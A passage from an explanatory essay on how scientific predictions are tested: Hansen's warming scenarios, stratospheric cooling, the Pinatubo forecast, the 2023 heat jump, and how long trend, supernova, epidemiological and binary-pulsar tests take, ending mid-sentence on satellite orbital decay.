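| Scenario | Growth of forcing | Score on temperature | Score after correcting for forcing |
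|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% faster than the best estimate of what happened | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Almost none after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B gave about 54% more warming than people measured over the next three decades. Critics have often cited this as a failure of climate models, but much of the excess came from the forcing. Hansen had expected more methane and more halocarbons, a group of industrial gases that includes the refrigerants that damage ozone. Dividing the two errors gives

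1.54 ÷ 1.27 = 1.21

so the model warmed by about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. The uncertainty in the measured temperatures and forcings is wide enough to include an error of that size, which is why Scenario B passed the corrected test.

Scenario C appears the most accurate of the three when judged by temperature alone but the least accurate after the correction, even though the same model produced them all. When forcing stops rising, the oceans keep warming for decades, and dividing that delayed warming by a small change in forcing gives a misleadingly large response. The method therefore works well only when the real and projected forcings grow at roughly similar rates.

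### A warm surface under a cold stratosphere

Many causes could raise the average surface temperature. Climatologists can distinguish between them by looking for a fingerprint, a pattern of change that one cause should produce and others should not.

In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated how carbon dioxide would affect the temperature of a single column of air. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2021), doubling the gas from 300 to 600 parts per million in their calculation warmed the surface by 2.36 °C but cooled the stratosphere, the layer that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up. A brighter sun should have warmed the whole column instead.

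The stratosphere gets most of its heat from ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet sunlight, and loses much of it through carbon dioxide, which radiates heat to space. Extra carbon dioxide makes the stratosphere better at shedding heat. In the thicker air of the troposphere, the layer below, extra carbon dioxide mostly makes it harder for heat to escape. As The Conversation (2025) explains, El Niño does not cool the stratosphere in this way either. (El Niño is a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and heats the air around the world.)

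Nobody could check the prediction properly in 1967. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature*, tested it with satellite measurements from 1986 to 2022. They found that the air between 25 and 50 kilometres up had cooled by 1 to 2 °C while the troposphere had warmed. The cooling also grew stronger with height, as Manabe and Wetherald had calculated.

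This is strong evidence against a brighter sun as the main cause, because a brighter sun would have warmed the stratosphere. It is weaker evidence against another human influence, the loss of ozone. Refrigerants and similar chemicals destroyed much of the ozone in the lower stratosphere in the late twentieth century, and that layer also cooled because it had less ozone to absorb sunlight. Higher up, changes in ozone matter less and carbon dioxide matters more, so measurements from there are a better test of carbon dioxide's effect.

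Ozone began to recover after governments banned the chemicals that deplete it, and the lower stratosphere has cooled more slowly this century. A recent review by the US Department of Energy disputed that the satellite record matched the fingerprint the models predicted. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes*, replied that the models reproduce the slowdown when they include the recovering ozone, and that the air higher up has kept cooling strongly. They didn't change any assumption after the fact, since chemists had expected the ozone to recover and the original prediction was that cooling would be strongest at the top.

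The stratosphere may also provide a future test. *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* proposes that if governments cut emissions sharply, the effect should appear there before it appears at the surface, where natural variability and the oceans' slow response would hide it for longer.

### The forecast after Pinatubo

Hansen had included an imaginary volcanic eruption in two of his 1988 scenarios, but he could not have foreseen the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991. It threw some 20 to 30 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where the gas formed a haze of acid droplets that reflected sunlight. Climatologists could predict the outcome of this natural experiment, which they could not have arranged themselves.

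About six months after Mount Pinatubo erupted, Hansen, Lacis and colleagues published a forecast in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (1992). They assumed that the haze would be nearly twice as thick as that from the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. Their model predicted that 1991 would still be one of the warmest years on record, but that the world would then cool by about half a degree before the warming resumed. While the test was under way, Hansen told The Christian Science Monitor that the eruption was "an acid test" of his ability to simulate the climate.

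*The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* (Parker, Wilson and colleagues) found that the eruption cooled the surface by up to 0.5 °C and the troposphere by up to 0.6 °C for some months in mid-1992. This roughly matched the predictions, though the match was weaker in the two northern winters after the eruption, when changes in the winds warmed the continents more than the model had allowed for.

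The forecast was risky because an El Niño was developing in 1991, which would normally have warmed the world, and the effects of earlier eruptions had been hard to distinguish from ordinary weather. The forecast also gave the size of the cooling and the approximate date.

But the eruption mainly tested the climate's fast response, because the haze was gone within a few years, before the oceans could adjust fully. Suppose that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm one climate by 3 °C and another by 4.5 °C. In a simple model with a typical upper ocean and a volcanic forcing that shrinks by almost two-thirds each year, the second climate's peak cooling is only about 7% greater than the first's. A good forecast for 1992 is therefore only weak evidence about which warming figure is right.

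The sun provides a smaller, repeating natural experiment because it brightens and dims slightly over a cycle of about 11 years. Li and Tung (2023) used this cycle in *Solar Cycle as a Distinct Line of Evidence* to estimate the transient climate response, which is the warming by the time steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled. Estimates from the past century's warming are imprecise because nobody knows exactly how much pollution particles have cooled the Earth, but those particles play no part in the solar cycle. Li and Tung's central estimate was 2.2 °C, in the middle of the range given by the latest models.

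### Simulated planets as a control group

A doctor running a trial compares treated patients with untreated ones. Climatologists have no untreated Earth, so they simulate one. In a control run, a computer model calculates centuries of weather with greenhouse gases, sunlight and volcanic activity held steady. Any trend must then come from the natural movement of heat between the oceans and the air. Climatologists cut a long run into pieces to see how large such trends usually are.

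Santer and colleagues cut the control runs of nine models into 37-year pieces, the length of their satellite record. The measured cooling of the upper stratosphere was more than ten times as large as the natural trends in those pieces.

They also compared whole patterns. The fingerprint was the average change, at each latitude and height, in simulations that included human influence. The signal measured how closely the satellite record came to resemble that fingerprint over time, and the noise measured how closely the control runs came to resemble it by chance. A signal more than three times the noise is unlikely to be natural. Including the upper stratosphere made the ratio of signal to noise about five times as large as for the lower layers alone.

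This comparison has a weakness that a medical trial does not, because the same models simulate both the treated and the untreated planets. If the models underestimate natural swings, the untreated planets will vary too little. *Lacking oceanic-driven internal multidecadal climate variability is compensated by forced variability* (2025) argues that models do miss slow swings driven by the oceans, and that changes caused by forcing compensate for this in simulations of the past.

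For the stratosphere, one can answer this objection much as Cornfield answered Fisher about smoking, by asking how large the error would have to be. To explain the observed changes, natural trends there would have to be more than ten times as large as those in nine models, and they would also have to cool the stratosphere while warming the air beneath it. At the surface the margin is smaller, so it matters more how well the control runs simulate natural variability.

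*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), an annual update, puts the average warming of 2016–2025 at 1.26 °C above the level of 1850–1900. It attributes 1.24 °C of this to people, with a range from 1.0 to 1.5 °C. Within that range, natural influences could have caused as much as about a fifth of the warming or cooled the planet slightly.

Dividing the human share among its causes is harder. A common method multiplies the warming that a model attributes to greenhouse gases by whatever factor best fits the observations. *Uncertainties in the attribution of greenhouse gas warming* (2016) found that different models still gave very different answers after this scaling, which suggests that it did not fully correct their errors. One model implied a transient climate response of between 0.72 and 1.65 °C, and another implied between 2.53 and 8.12 °C. Averages over several models gave narrower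 ranges, such as 1.84 to 2.40 °C, but a study that relied on a single model could have been badly misleading.

### Are the models fitted to the answer?

Climate models can't simulate every cloud, so modellers represent clouds and other small-scale processes with approximate formulas. They then tune the model, adjusting the numbers in these formulas until the simulated climate looks realistic. Sceptics object that a tuned model will match the past whether or not its physics is right.

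Pollution particles show how this could happen. They cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds, but the size of the effect is poorly known. Farago, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of the influence of anthropogenic and natural factors*, use the IPCC's range of −0.4 to −1.7 W/m². Suppose that greenhouse gases add 3.5 W/m² and the world has warmed by 1.2 °C. Ignoring the delay from the oceans, the two ends of the range give:

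| Forcing from particles | Total forcing | Warming per W/m² needed to fit the past | Warming if the particles disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.1 | 0.39 °C | 1.4 °C |
| −1.7 | 1.8 | 0.67 °C | 2.3 °C |

Both models reproduce the past perfectly, but the temperatures they predict if people cleaned the air differ by almost a degree. A good fit to the twentieth century is therefore weak evidence for either model.

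Hausfather and colleagues accept that simulations of the past are not always independent of tuning, so they tested projections only against temperatures from the years after publication. No modeller in 1975 could have tuned a model to the temperatures of 2005. The same reasoning applies to the predictions about stratospheric cooling and the Pinatubo eruption.

Checking projections against later observations works less well for today's models, which are far more complicated than the ones that passed this test. Most of their projections can be compared with only a few years of new data. Past climates offer a quicker test, provided that nobody has used them to tune the models. About 20,000 years ago, at the coldest point of the last ice age, the Earth was roughly 5 to 7 °C colder than just before industrialization. Geologists infer this from fossils and chemical traces, and ice cores preserve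 samples of the air from that time.

In 2021 Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran this test on a leading American model, CESM2, which predicts more than 5 °C of eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. The model made the ice age more than 11 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate. They traced the excess cooling to the way the model's clouds respond to temperature, and concluded that its projections of future warming were probably too high as well. The model failed even though it had been tuned to recent climate, which shows that a test against the past can be severe. But the test also relies on auxiliary assumptions about how large the ice sheets were and how much dust was in the air.

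### Models that warm too fast

Other models of CESM2's generation also predicted high warming. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that doubling carbon dioxide would probably cause between 2.5 and 4 °C of eventual warming, but several of the newest models gave more than 5 °C. The IPCC gave more weight to models consistent with observed warming instead of averaging them all equally. This is a sensible way to forecast, but the observed warming can no longer serve as an independent test of the result.

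Models also tend to simulate more warming in the troposphere than satellites have measured. Santer and colleagues give several possible reasons, including errors in the forcing and in the models' response, remaining errors in the satellite data, and the timing of natural variations in the Pacific.

The Pacific is the most puzzling of these. From about 1980 until the early 2020s, the western tropical Pacific warmed while much of the eastern part stayed cool or cooled slightly. Most models simulated warming in the east too. The difference affects global temperature because it changes low cloud cover. The warm water in the west sets the temperature of the upper air throughout the tropics. If the west warms and the east does not, warm air lies over cool air in the east, which keeps moisture near the sea surface and helps low clouds form. These clouds reflect sunlight and slow global warming.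 Climatologists call this the pattern effect.

The temperature record so far fits two explanations of the cool eastern Pacific. If the cooling was a natural swing, the models may be right about the long run, and warming should speed up when the pattern reverses. If greenhouse gases helped to cause it, the models misrepresent how the Pacific responds to them, and may keep getting regional rainfall and the pace of warming wrong.

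The strength of the climate's response may also have changed over time. *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (2026) compares a simple model with the observed warming and concludes that feedbacks, the processes that amplify or damp warming, have weakened since the 1960s, a result it calls puzzling. The estimate is rough, but if it is right, a single figure for warming per unit of forcing cannot show this change.

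### The unexpected heat of 2023

Between 2022 and 2023 the average surface temperature rose by about 0.3 °C, which few forecasters had expected. An El Niño was developing, but the warming came months before an El Niño usually has its main effect.

Climatologists disagreed about how serious this was. In *'Humbling, and a bit worrying'* (2024), Gavin Schmidt of NASA said that existing models could not fully explain 2023. He thought better data might solve the problem, but that the climate system might also be changing in ways that made the past a poor guide. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania called the claim that 2023 was inconsistent with the models "simply wrong" and compared that year's warming with the warming of 2014–2016.

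Farago and colleagues later worked out how much each known influence had contributed. They fitted a simple climate model to temperatures from 1850 to 2019, then supplied it with the conditions of the following years.

| Influence | Contribution to the rise from 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|
| El Niño replacing its cool opposite, La Niña | 0.092 °C |
| Indian Ocean Dipole, a natural swing in sea temperatures | 0.075 °C |
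| Warm North Atlantic | 0.070 °C |
| Brighter sun | 0.025 °C |
| Human influence, apart from ships | about 0.022 °C |
| Less sulphur from ships (higher of two estimates) | about 0.006 °C |

These add up to about 0.29 °C, nearly the whole rise. Earlier accounts left out the Indian Ocean and fell about 0.09 °C short.

The sum is impressive, but it doesn't fully explain the warmth. The North Atlantic is part of the surface whose temperature the model is meant to explain, so including its warmth doesn't show what caused it. When Farago and colleagues removed the North Atlantic's short-term fluctuations, its contribution fell to 0.008 °C and the model's estimate was again too low. The Indian Ocean Dipole had explained less than 3% of the variation in global temperature before 2020. Its swing in 2023 was close to the largest on record, so it may have had a real effect, but the researchers already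 knew that the model left some of the warmth unexplained when they included it.

In January 2020 a new international rule created an accidental experiment on pollution particles by cutting the permitted sulphur in ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. Farago and colleagues estimate that this had warmed the world by about 0.03 to 0.04 °C by the end of 2024. Cleaner fuel may also explain part of the North Atlantic's warmth, but studies disagree about how much.

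In *Physical understanding of the extreme global temperature jump in 2023*, Mex, Cassou and colleagues (2026) focus on August to October, when the jump was most unusual, and attribute most of it to the way this El Niño began. Three years of La Niña had left the eastern Pacific very cool and cloudy. When it warmed quickly in 2023, the low clouds thinned and the sea absorbed more sunlight. Meanwhile, the western Pacific stayed warm and rainy, which is uncommon during an El Niño, and the rain released heat into the air earlier in the year than usual.

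If this is right, known physics can explain the 2023 jump. But jumps like it are extremely rare in large sets of simulations. The 2023 jump may have been a rare event, or the models may be poor at producing this kind of El Niño. With only one such year on record, nobody can yet estimate how often such jumps should occur.

### A record El Niño

The next big El Niño came in 2026. *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that November was 2.05 °C warmer than the pre-industrial average in ERA5, a European data set. This was the first month above 2 °C, and it beat the previous record by 0.27 °C. Other data sets differ from ERA5 by as much as 0.1 °C, so some may put November below 2 °C.

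The cause is easier to identify this time. The tropical Pacific was about half a degree warmer than in the same phase of the strongest earlier El Niño on record. Past El Niños have pushed the hottest month 0.35 to 0.45 °C above the long-term trend, and November was 0.59 °C above it. A spike as large as the one in 2016, added to today's trend, would have reached about 1.9 °C.

Even so, November surprised forecasters. On 3 November, *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) put the chance that 2026 would be the warmest year in ERA5 at less than 20%. Four weeks later, 2026 was level with 2024.

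Estimates of the underlying trend are less certain than the monthly figures. Hausfather's curve now rises by 0.34 °C per decade, about twice the rate between 1970 and 2000. However, such a curve is sensitive to its last few points, which include a record El Niño. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* estimates the human contribution alone at 0.27 °C per decade, with a range from 0.2 to 0.4. It attributes the high rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker cooling from pollution particles.

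The Earth will also keep warming, because it absorbs more energy than it sends back to space. This energy imbalance has risen from about 0.5 W/m² in the 2000s to about 1.25 W/m² over the past decade. Greenhouse gases and cleaner air explain some of the rise, but climatologists have not agreed how much of it comes from clouds responding to warming and how much from natural variability.

Hausfather has also forecast that 2027 will be about 1.7 °C above pre-industrial levels, with a 96% chance of a new record. Predicting only a record would be fairly safe, because a strong El Niño usually has its largest effect on global temperature in the year after it develops. Predicting 1.7 °C is riskier. If 2027 is much cooler, the estimated trend could be wrong, or the El Niño could have faded sooner than expected.

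## How long a test takes

Climatologists will know by early 2028 whether 2027 was as warm as Hausfather forecast, while astronomers must wait about 70 years for supernova Ares to appear again. Both predictions included a date, but many predictions don't. A theory may imply only that temperatures are rising, that a star in our galaxy will eventually explode, that a chemical causes a disease, or that two stars are slowly spiralling together. The waiting time then depends on how fast evidence builds up, which researchers can often estimate before they start.

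### Slow trends

A trend is hard to detect until it has outgrown the ups and downs around it. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give an approximate formula for how many years of monthly measurements this takes:

years needed = [(3.3 × noise ÷ trend) × √((1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

The trend is the change per year, and the noise is the typical size of the monthly departures from the trend after allowing for the seasons. The symbol φ is the correlation between one month's departure and the next. It is 0 if an unusually warm month does not help predict the next month, and close to 1 if warm spells last a long time.

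Suppose the noise is 0.1 °C, φ is 0.6 and the trend is 0.02 °C a year, somewhat slower than the Earth is now warming. The first part of the formula is 3.3 × 0.1 ÷ 0.02 = 16.5, and the square root is 2. Their product is 33, and 33^(2/3) is about 10, so the wait is about 10 years. Halving the trend raises it to about 16 years.

The number 3.3 depends on how sure the researchers want to be. They count a trend as real if their estimate of it is at least twice its standard error, and they want a 90% chance of reaching that level. The estimate may come out low by chance, so the true trend has to be about 3.3 standard errors. The power is 2/3 because a longer record contains more months and also gives the trend more time to grow, so the standard error falls faster than the record lengthens. Halving the trend therefore lengthens the wait by about 60% rather than doubling it.

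Weatherhead and colleagues also made a more exact calculation, which gives these waits for noise of 0.1 °C:

| φ | Years to detect 0.02 °C a year | Years to detect 0.01 °C a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| 0.8 | 12.8 | 20.7 |

When φ is high, neighbouring months partly repeat the same information, and a long warm spell can look like a trend. An investigator who ignores this will think she has enough data years before she does. The formula works only for monthly data. Using yearly averages and the correlation between one year and the next gives a time less than half as long as it should be.

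Researchers planning a new record rarely know φ well. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that detecting a trend of 0.3% a year would take about 14 years. If φ were estimated from only two years of data, the true time could be anywhere from 9 to 20 years.

### Rare events

For events that happen at random, the calculation needs only the average interval between them, T. The chance of seeing at least one within a time t is

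1 − e^(−t/T)

This reaches 95% when t is 3.0 times T. The chance of seeing one within a single average interval is only 63%.

Physicists who study supernovae face such a wait. When a star of more than about eight solar masses runs out of fuel, its core collapses and releases a burst of neutrinos within seconds. The neutrinos come straight from the core, which light cannot escape, so they can test theories of how the star explodes. Detectors have recorded such a burst only once, in 1987, from a star in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy. They detected enough neutrinos to confirm that the core had collapsed, but too few to test many details. A collapse in our own galaxy would usually be closer and give a much stronger signal.

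Rozwadowska, Vissani and Cappellaro (2020), in *On the rate of core collapse supernovae in the Milky Way*, combined several kinds of evidence to estimate a rate of 1.63 ± 0.46 a century, or one every 61 years on average. At that rate, astronomers would have to wait about 180 years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and 42 years for a 50% chance.

The rate of core-collapse supernovae in the Milky Way is poorly known. *Core-collapse supernova detections from Einstein Telescope within the Milky Way* (Giudice, De Santis and colleagues, 2026) calculates 1.9 a century from the star formation rate, but the other estimates it lists range from 0.5 to 7.2. A 95% chance of at least one supernova would take about 600 years at the lowest rate and about 40 at the highest.

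The absence of an event can also be evidence. According to Rozwadowska and colleagues, neutrino detectors had by early 2020 monitored the galaxy for the equivalent of about 40 years without recording a collapse. The chance of recording none in that time is about 52% if the rate is 1.63 a century, but only about 6% if it is 7.2. The lack of detections therefore counts against the higher figure, which is the highest estimate and comes from counting neutron stars.

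Supernovae in our galaxy come from many unconnected stars, so a long quiet period does not make one overdue. After 40 years without one, the expected wait is still about 61 years. T Coronae Borealis, by contrast, becomes more likely to erupt as gas piles up on it.

### Diseases

Epidemiologists usually see plenty of cases, but they need enough of them to tell a higher risk from bad luck. Suppose they want to know whether an exposure raises the risk of a disease by half, which they call a relative risk of 1.5. If equal numbers of people are exposed and unexposed, the number of cases they need is roughly

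4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln relative risk)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a relative risk of 1.5, the formula gives 31.4 ÷ 0.164, or about 190 cases.

If 1 in 1,000 unexposed people develop the disease each year, 1.5 in 1,000 exposed people do, an average of 1.25 in 1,000. To collect 190 cases, the investigators need about 150,000 person-years, for example 15,000 people followed for ten years. Smaller effects take far longer to detect, and a relative risk of 1.25 would require about 630 cases and 560,000 person-years.

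A test takes less time when the disease is more common. *Unravelling the impact of ethnicity on health in Europe* describes a study of 30,000 people in which about 375 should have a heart attack within five years. That many cases would give a 90% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.51, even if only a fifth of the people were exposed.

These calculations leave out the delay between exposure and disease. Following 150,000 people for one year gives as many person-years as following 15,000 for ten. But if a chemical takes 20 years to cause cancer, neither study will show an effect in newly exposed people. The investigators must extend the follow-up by the length of the delay or find people whose exposure began long ago. A larger study also doesn't remove confounding.

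### Effects that accumulate

In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a spinning neutron star whose beam of radio waves sweeps past the Earth, in orbit around another compact star. The two stars circle each other every 7.75 hours. General relativity predicts that they lose energy by giving off gravitational waves, so their orbit should shrink and each circuit should take slightly less time than the one before.

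The difference between one orbit and the next is about 68 billionths of a second, far too small to measure directly. But the differences add up. The second orbit ends early by one step, the third by that step plus a slightly larger gain, and so on, much as a steadily accelerating car pulls further and further ahead of one at constant speed. The total shift in the time when the stars are closest together is

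shift = ½ × (rate of change of the period ÷ period) × time²

Weisberg and Huang (2016), in *Relativistic Measurements from Timing the Binary Pulsar PSR B1913+16*, give a rate of 2.42 × 10⁻¹² seconds per second and a period of 27,907 seconds. Thirty years is about 9.47 × 10⁸ seconds, so the shift is

½ × (2.42 × 10⁻¹² ÷ 27,907) × (9.47 × 10⁸)² = 39 seconds

After one year the shift would have been only 0.04 seconds, and after four years about 0.7. That was enough for Taylor to announce in 1978 that the orbit was shrinking as predicted. By 2006 the shift had passed 43 seconds, according to *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016).

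This was a demanding test because general relativity gave a single value for how fast the orbit should shrink once the masses of the two stars were known. Astronomers worked out those masses from other effects of relativity, including the slow turning of the orbit. Weisberg and Huang found that the measured rate was 0.9983 ± 0.0016 times the predicted one.

By then, however, further waiting was no longer improving the test much. The sun and the pulsar move around the galaxy on different paths, which slightly changes the orbital period that astronomers observe. To correct for this, they need to know the pulsar's distance. *Timing Measurements of the Relativistic Binary Pulsar PSR B1913+16* (Weisberg, Nice and Taylor, 2010) had already reported that uncertainty about this distance and the galaxy's motion exceeded the timing error. Their ratio was 0.997 ± 0.002. The improvement in 2016 came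 mainly from better measurements of the galaxy, not from more years of observing the pulsar.

The pulsar may also disappear from view. Its axis slowly wobbles, so its beam sweeps across a different part of the sky each year. Weisberg and Taylor, in *Relativistic Binary Pulsar B1913+16*, describe a model in which the beam misses the Earth after 2025, and *Search for Periodic Radio Signals from Double Neutron Star System Companions* (2026) repeats that forecast. Weisberg and Huang warned that the pulsar might disappear before they could measure some other effects, which would need another decade or so of observations.

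### Watching more cases

If a galaxy like ours has a core-collapse supernova every 61 years on average, a survey of 61 such galaxies should find about one a year. Observing many objects at once is the simplest way to shorten the wait for a rare event, and astronomers have used it to study the light of many supernovae.

Watching many galaxies at once works less well for signals that fade with distance. Neutrino detectors caught only a few particles even from the Large Magellanic Cloud, so they cannot monitor thousands of distant galaxies. Giudice and colleagues estimate that the Einstein Telescope, a planned gravitational-wave observatory, could detect a typical collapse up to about 330,000 light years away. That range would cover our galaxy and part of the Magellanic Clouds, but not Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

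Using other galaxies also requires assuming that they resemble ours. Supernovae observed in other galaxies imply a rate of 1.95 ± 0.41 a century for the Milky Way, but astronomers are unsure which type of galaxy ours is. When Rozwadowska and colleagues allowed for this, the range widened to between 0.9 and 4.0 a century. Astronomers have only one sky in which to observe the largest patterns in the cosmic microwave background, so waiting cannot remove the resulting uncertainty, called cosmic variance.

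Epidemiologists can recruit more people. The UK Biobank study enrolled 500,000, and its planners wanted 5,000 to 10,000 cases of each disease to detect relative odds of 1.3 to 1.5 (*UK Biobank*). This is far more than 190, but the number of cases needed rises quickly when an exposure is uncommon or when investigators test so many possible causes that they need a stricter threshold. For example, if 10% of people are exposed and the chance of a false alarm must be below one in ten million, detecting a relative risk of 1.3 takes about 6,000 cases.

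Besides the expense, researchers face a trade-off in choosing whom to recruit. Older people become ill sooner, which shortens the wait, but some may already have early disease that has changed their habits or blood test results. If people start walking less because their hearts are failing, inactivity will look more harmful than it is. UK Biobank compromised by recruiting people aged 40 to 69.

Following people for longer can be more effective than adding more people to a study. *Feasibility of a cohort study on health risks caused by occupational exposure*, which considers workers exposed to radio waves, estimates that 180 of 5,000 women would die within 15 years. With twice as many women, about 360 would die in that time. If the study instead followed the original 5,000 for 30 years, 1,115 would die, because the risk of death rises with age.

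### Searching old records

Archives can remove the wait if they already contain the necessary data. Finnish researchers used a national birth register to study exposures before birth. According to *The MATEX cohort*, the study has a 90% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.5 for a condition that affects 1 in 1,000 births, if at least 10% of the mothers were exposed. But some of the information in the register goes back only to 2004, so tests that depend on it have fewer births to draw on.

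Astronomers have used much older records to estimate how often stars explode in our galaxy. Rozwadowska and colleagues treat Chinese observations as essentially complete from the eighth century, and count two core-collapse supernovae in them, in 1054 and 1181. Dust hides most supernovae in the galaxy, and the researchers assume that only one in 16 is visible. Two sightings in 1,300 years therefore imply about 2.5 supernovae of this type a century.

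That figure is uncertain. Giudice and colleagues report that astronomers have since linked the supernova of 1181 to a different kind of explosion, which cuts the estimate to about 1.2. They also cite a model in which about a third of core-collapse supernovae would have been visible, which would reduce it by a further factor of five. The Chinese astronomers could not measure spectra or see through dust, and nobody can repeat their observations with modern instruments.

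### Looking for a larger signal

Researchers can also save time by finding a case where the effect is stronger. Since 1974, astronomers have discovered pairs of neutron stars with much shorter orbits than Hulse and Taylor's pair. These pairs lose energy faster for their size, so the shift builds up more quickly.

| System | Orbit | Discovery and result | Measured shrinkage ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
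| Hulse–Taylor pulsar | 7 h 45 min | 1974, 2016 | 0.9983 ± 0.0016 |
| Double Pulsar | 2 h 27 min | 2003, 2021 | 0.999963 ± 0.000063 |
| PSR J1946+2052 | 1 h 53 min | 2017, 2025 | 1.00005 ± 0.00091 |

In *The double neutron star PSR J1946+2052* (2025), Meng, Freire and colleagues obtained the last result from only seven years of data. It was more precise than the result from over three decades of observing the Hulse–Taylor pulsar. By the formula above, the shift in PSR J1946+2052 reaches 6.6 seconds in seven years, compared with 2.1 seconds for the Hulse–Taylor pulsar.

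The short orbit also makes the pulsar's axis turn faster, by about 8 degrees a year instead of 1.2, and this changes the shape of the radio pulses. If astronomers compare every pulse with one standard shape, the change makes some pulses seem early or late. Meng and colleagues corrected for this by assuming, among other things, that the beam is a hollow circular cone. Their test required less waiting but relied on an extra auxiliary assumption.

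The Double Pulsar gives the best test of all, partly because it is closer. *Gravity experiments with radio pulsars* (2024) explains that it is about ten times closer than the Hulse–Taylor pulsar, so astronomers can measure its distance directly. Choosing a closer system removed an error that longer observation could not. But the axes turn in this system too, and as a result the radio beam of one of its two pulsars stopped reaching the Earth in 2008.

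Climatologists can choose where to measure, but the place with the largest trend may also have the most noise. Weatherhead and colleagues compared 14 American stations that recorded ultraviolet light. If the trend were 5% a decade everywhere, it would take 16 years to detect in Tucson and 20 in Detroit, because Tucson's sunlight varies less from month to month. But past changes in ozone suggested a larger trend in Detroit. With the trends expected from those changes, detection would take 26 years in Detroit and 30 in Tucson. On Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where the expected trend was very small, it would take 97 years. Choosing Detroit would shorten the test, but the result would only describe the trend there.

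Removing noise from the data can shorten a test as much as a larger trend would. The concentration of sulphate in rain depends partly on how much rain falls. Oehlert (1994), in *The Ability of Wet Deposition Networks to Detect Temporal Trends*, found that adjusting for rainfall made trends much easier to detect. Models predicted that sulphate in the eastern United States would fall by about 30% by 2005, and he estimated that the fall should be detectable by about 1997. Measuring the fall accurately enough to test the predicted 30% would take several more years.

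### Early indicators

Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. *The Semmelweis Study* describes a plan to follow about 6,200 university workers for five years. Heart attacks and strokes would be rare in a group that small, but high blood pressure would not. To detect a relative risk of 1.5, the study needs about 420 exposed people if the outcome is high blood pressure and about 1,470 if it is diabetes, which is less common.

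Relying on an indicator requires the further assumption that changing it will change the outcome. This assumption failed for HDL cholesterol, because raising it with evacetrapib did not reduce heart attacks and similar events. An indicator is safer when researchers know how it is connected to the outcome, as they do for the stratosphere's early response to cuts in carbon dioxide. Even so, researchers could not tell from that response how long the oceans will delay the change at the surface.

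### What a gap in the record does

The effect of an interruption depends on what researchers are measuring. A trend is particularly vulnerable if the instrument changes during the gap. Suppose a new thermometer reads 0.1 °C higher than the old one, and it replaces the old one halfway through a ten-year record. If nobody notices, and the monthly departures are independent of each other, the false step adds

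1.5 × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.015 °C a year

to the estimated trend. That is three-quarters of the trend of 0.02 °C a year in the earlier example.

If researchers know when the change happened but not how large it was, they can estimate the step along with the trend. But a step and a slope are hard to tell apart in noisy data. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a step of unknown size in the middle of a record lengthens the wait by roughly 50%, so the ten-year test would take about 15 years. A step nearer the beginning or end adds less time.

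Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while reduces the problem. In one of their examples, a step in the middle of a ten-year record made the trend 1.8 times as uncertain as in an unbroken record. Good comparison measurements reduced this to 1.2 times. This overlap requires someone to pay to keep the old instrument running after the new one has started working.

A gap in observations did much less harm to the test using the Hulse–Taylor pulsar. In the 1990s, engineers upgraded the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, which interrupted regular observations for several years. The stars kept orbiting, and the total shift kept growing. Weisberg and Taylor, in *The Relativistic Binary Pulsar B1913+16*, found that the later measurements still agreed with general relativity. They did not need observations of the missing orbits, because each new measurement included the shift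 from all the earlier orbits. They could also count the missing orbits reliably, since the shift was only seconds and each orbit took nearly eight hours.

A supernova's neutrino burst lasts only seconds and does not repeat. If every detector were switched off for five years, astronomers would have about an 8% chance of missing a burst from a supernova in our galaxy. They might still see the supernova's light or find its remnant centuries later, but they would wait an average of 61 years for another chance to record the neutrinos from one.

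## How errors are found in records that cannot be made again

Nobody can remeasure the air temperature of 1990. If a satellite recorded it wrongly, climatologists have to work out the error from other evidence, such as the readings of different instruments or quantities that should add up. Astronomers found the half-day timing error behind the merger forecast for KIC 9832227 by checking previously unused archival observations. Other errors have lasted from a few months to several decades.

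### Sinking satellites

In 1990 Roy Spencer and John Christy used data from American weather satellites to publish a temperature record going back to 1979. The satellites measure microwaves from oxygen in the air, which get stronger as the air warms. By the mid-1990s the record showed the lower atmosphere cooling by 0.05 °C a decade, while surface thermometers showed warming of 0.13 °C a decade. People who doubted global warming often cited the satellite record.

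To isolate the lowest few kilometres of air, Spencer and Christy combined two views from each satellite. A sensor looking almost straight down receives more microwaves from near the ground. A slanting view passes through more air and records a higher layer. In 1992 they published the formula

lower-air temperature = 4 × (near-vertical view) − 3 × (slanting view)

which cancels most of the signal from higher up.

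In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel, of the Californian company Remote Sensing Systems, pointed out that the satellites were sinking. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere lowered them by an average of 1.2 kilometres a year. From a lower orbit, the slanting view meets the curved Earth less obliquely, passes through less air and picks up more from the warmer layers below. This added a false warming of 0.052 °C a decade to the slanting view and 0.008 °C to the near-vertical one, which the formula turned into a false cooling:

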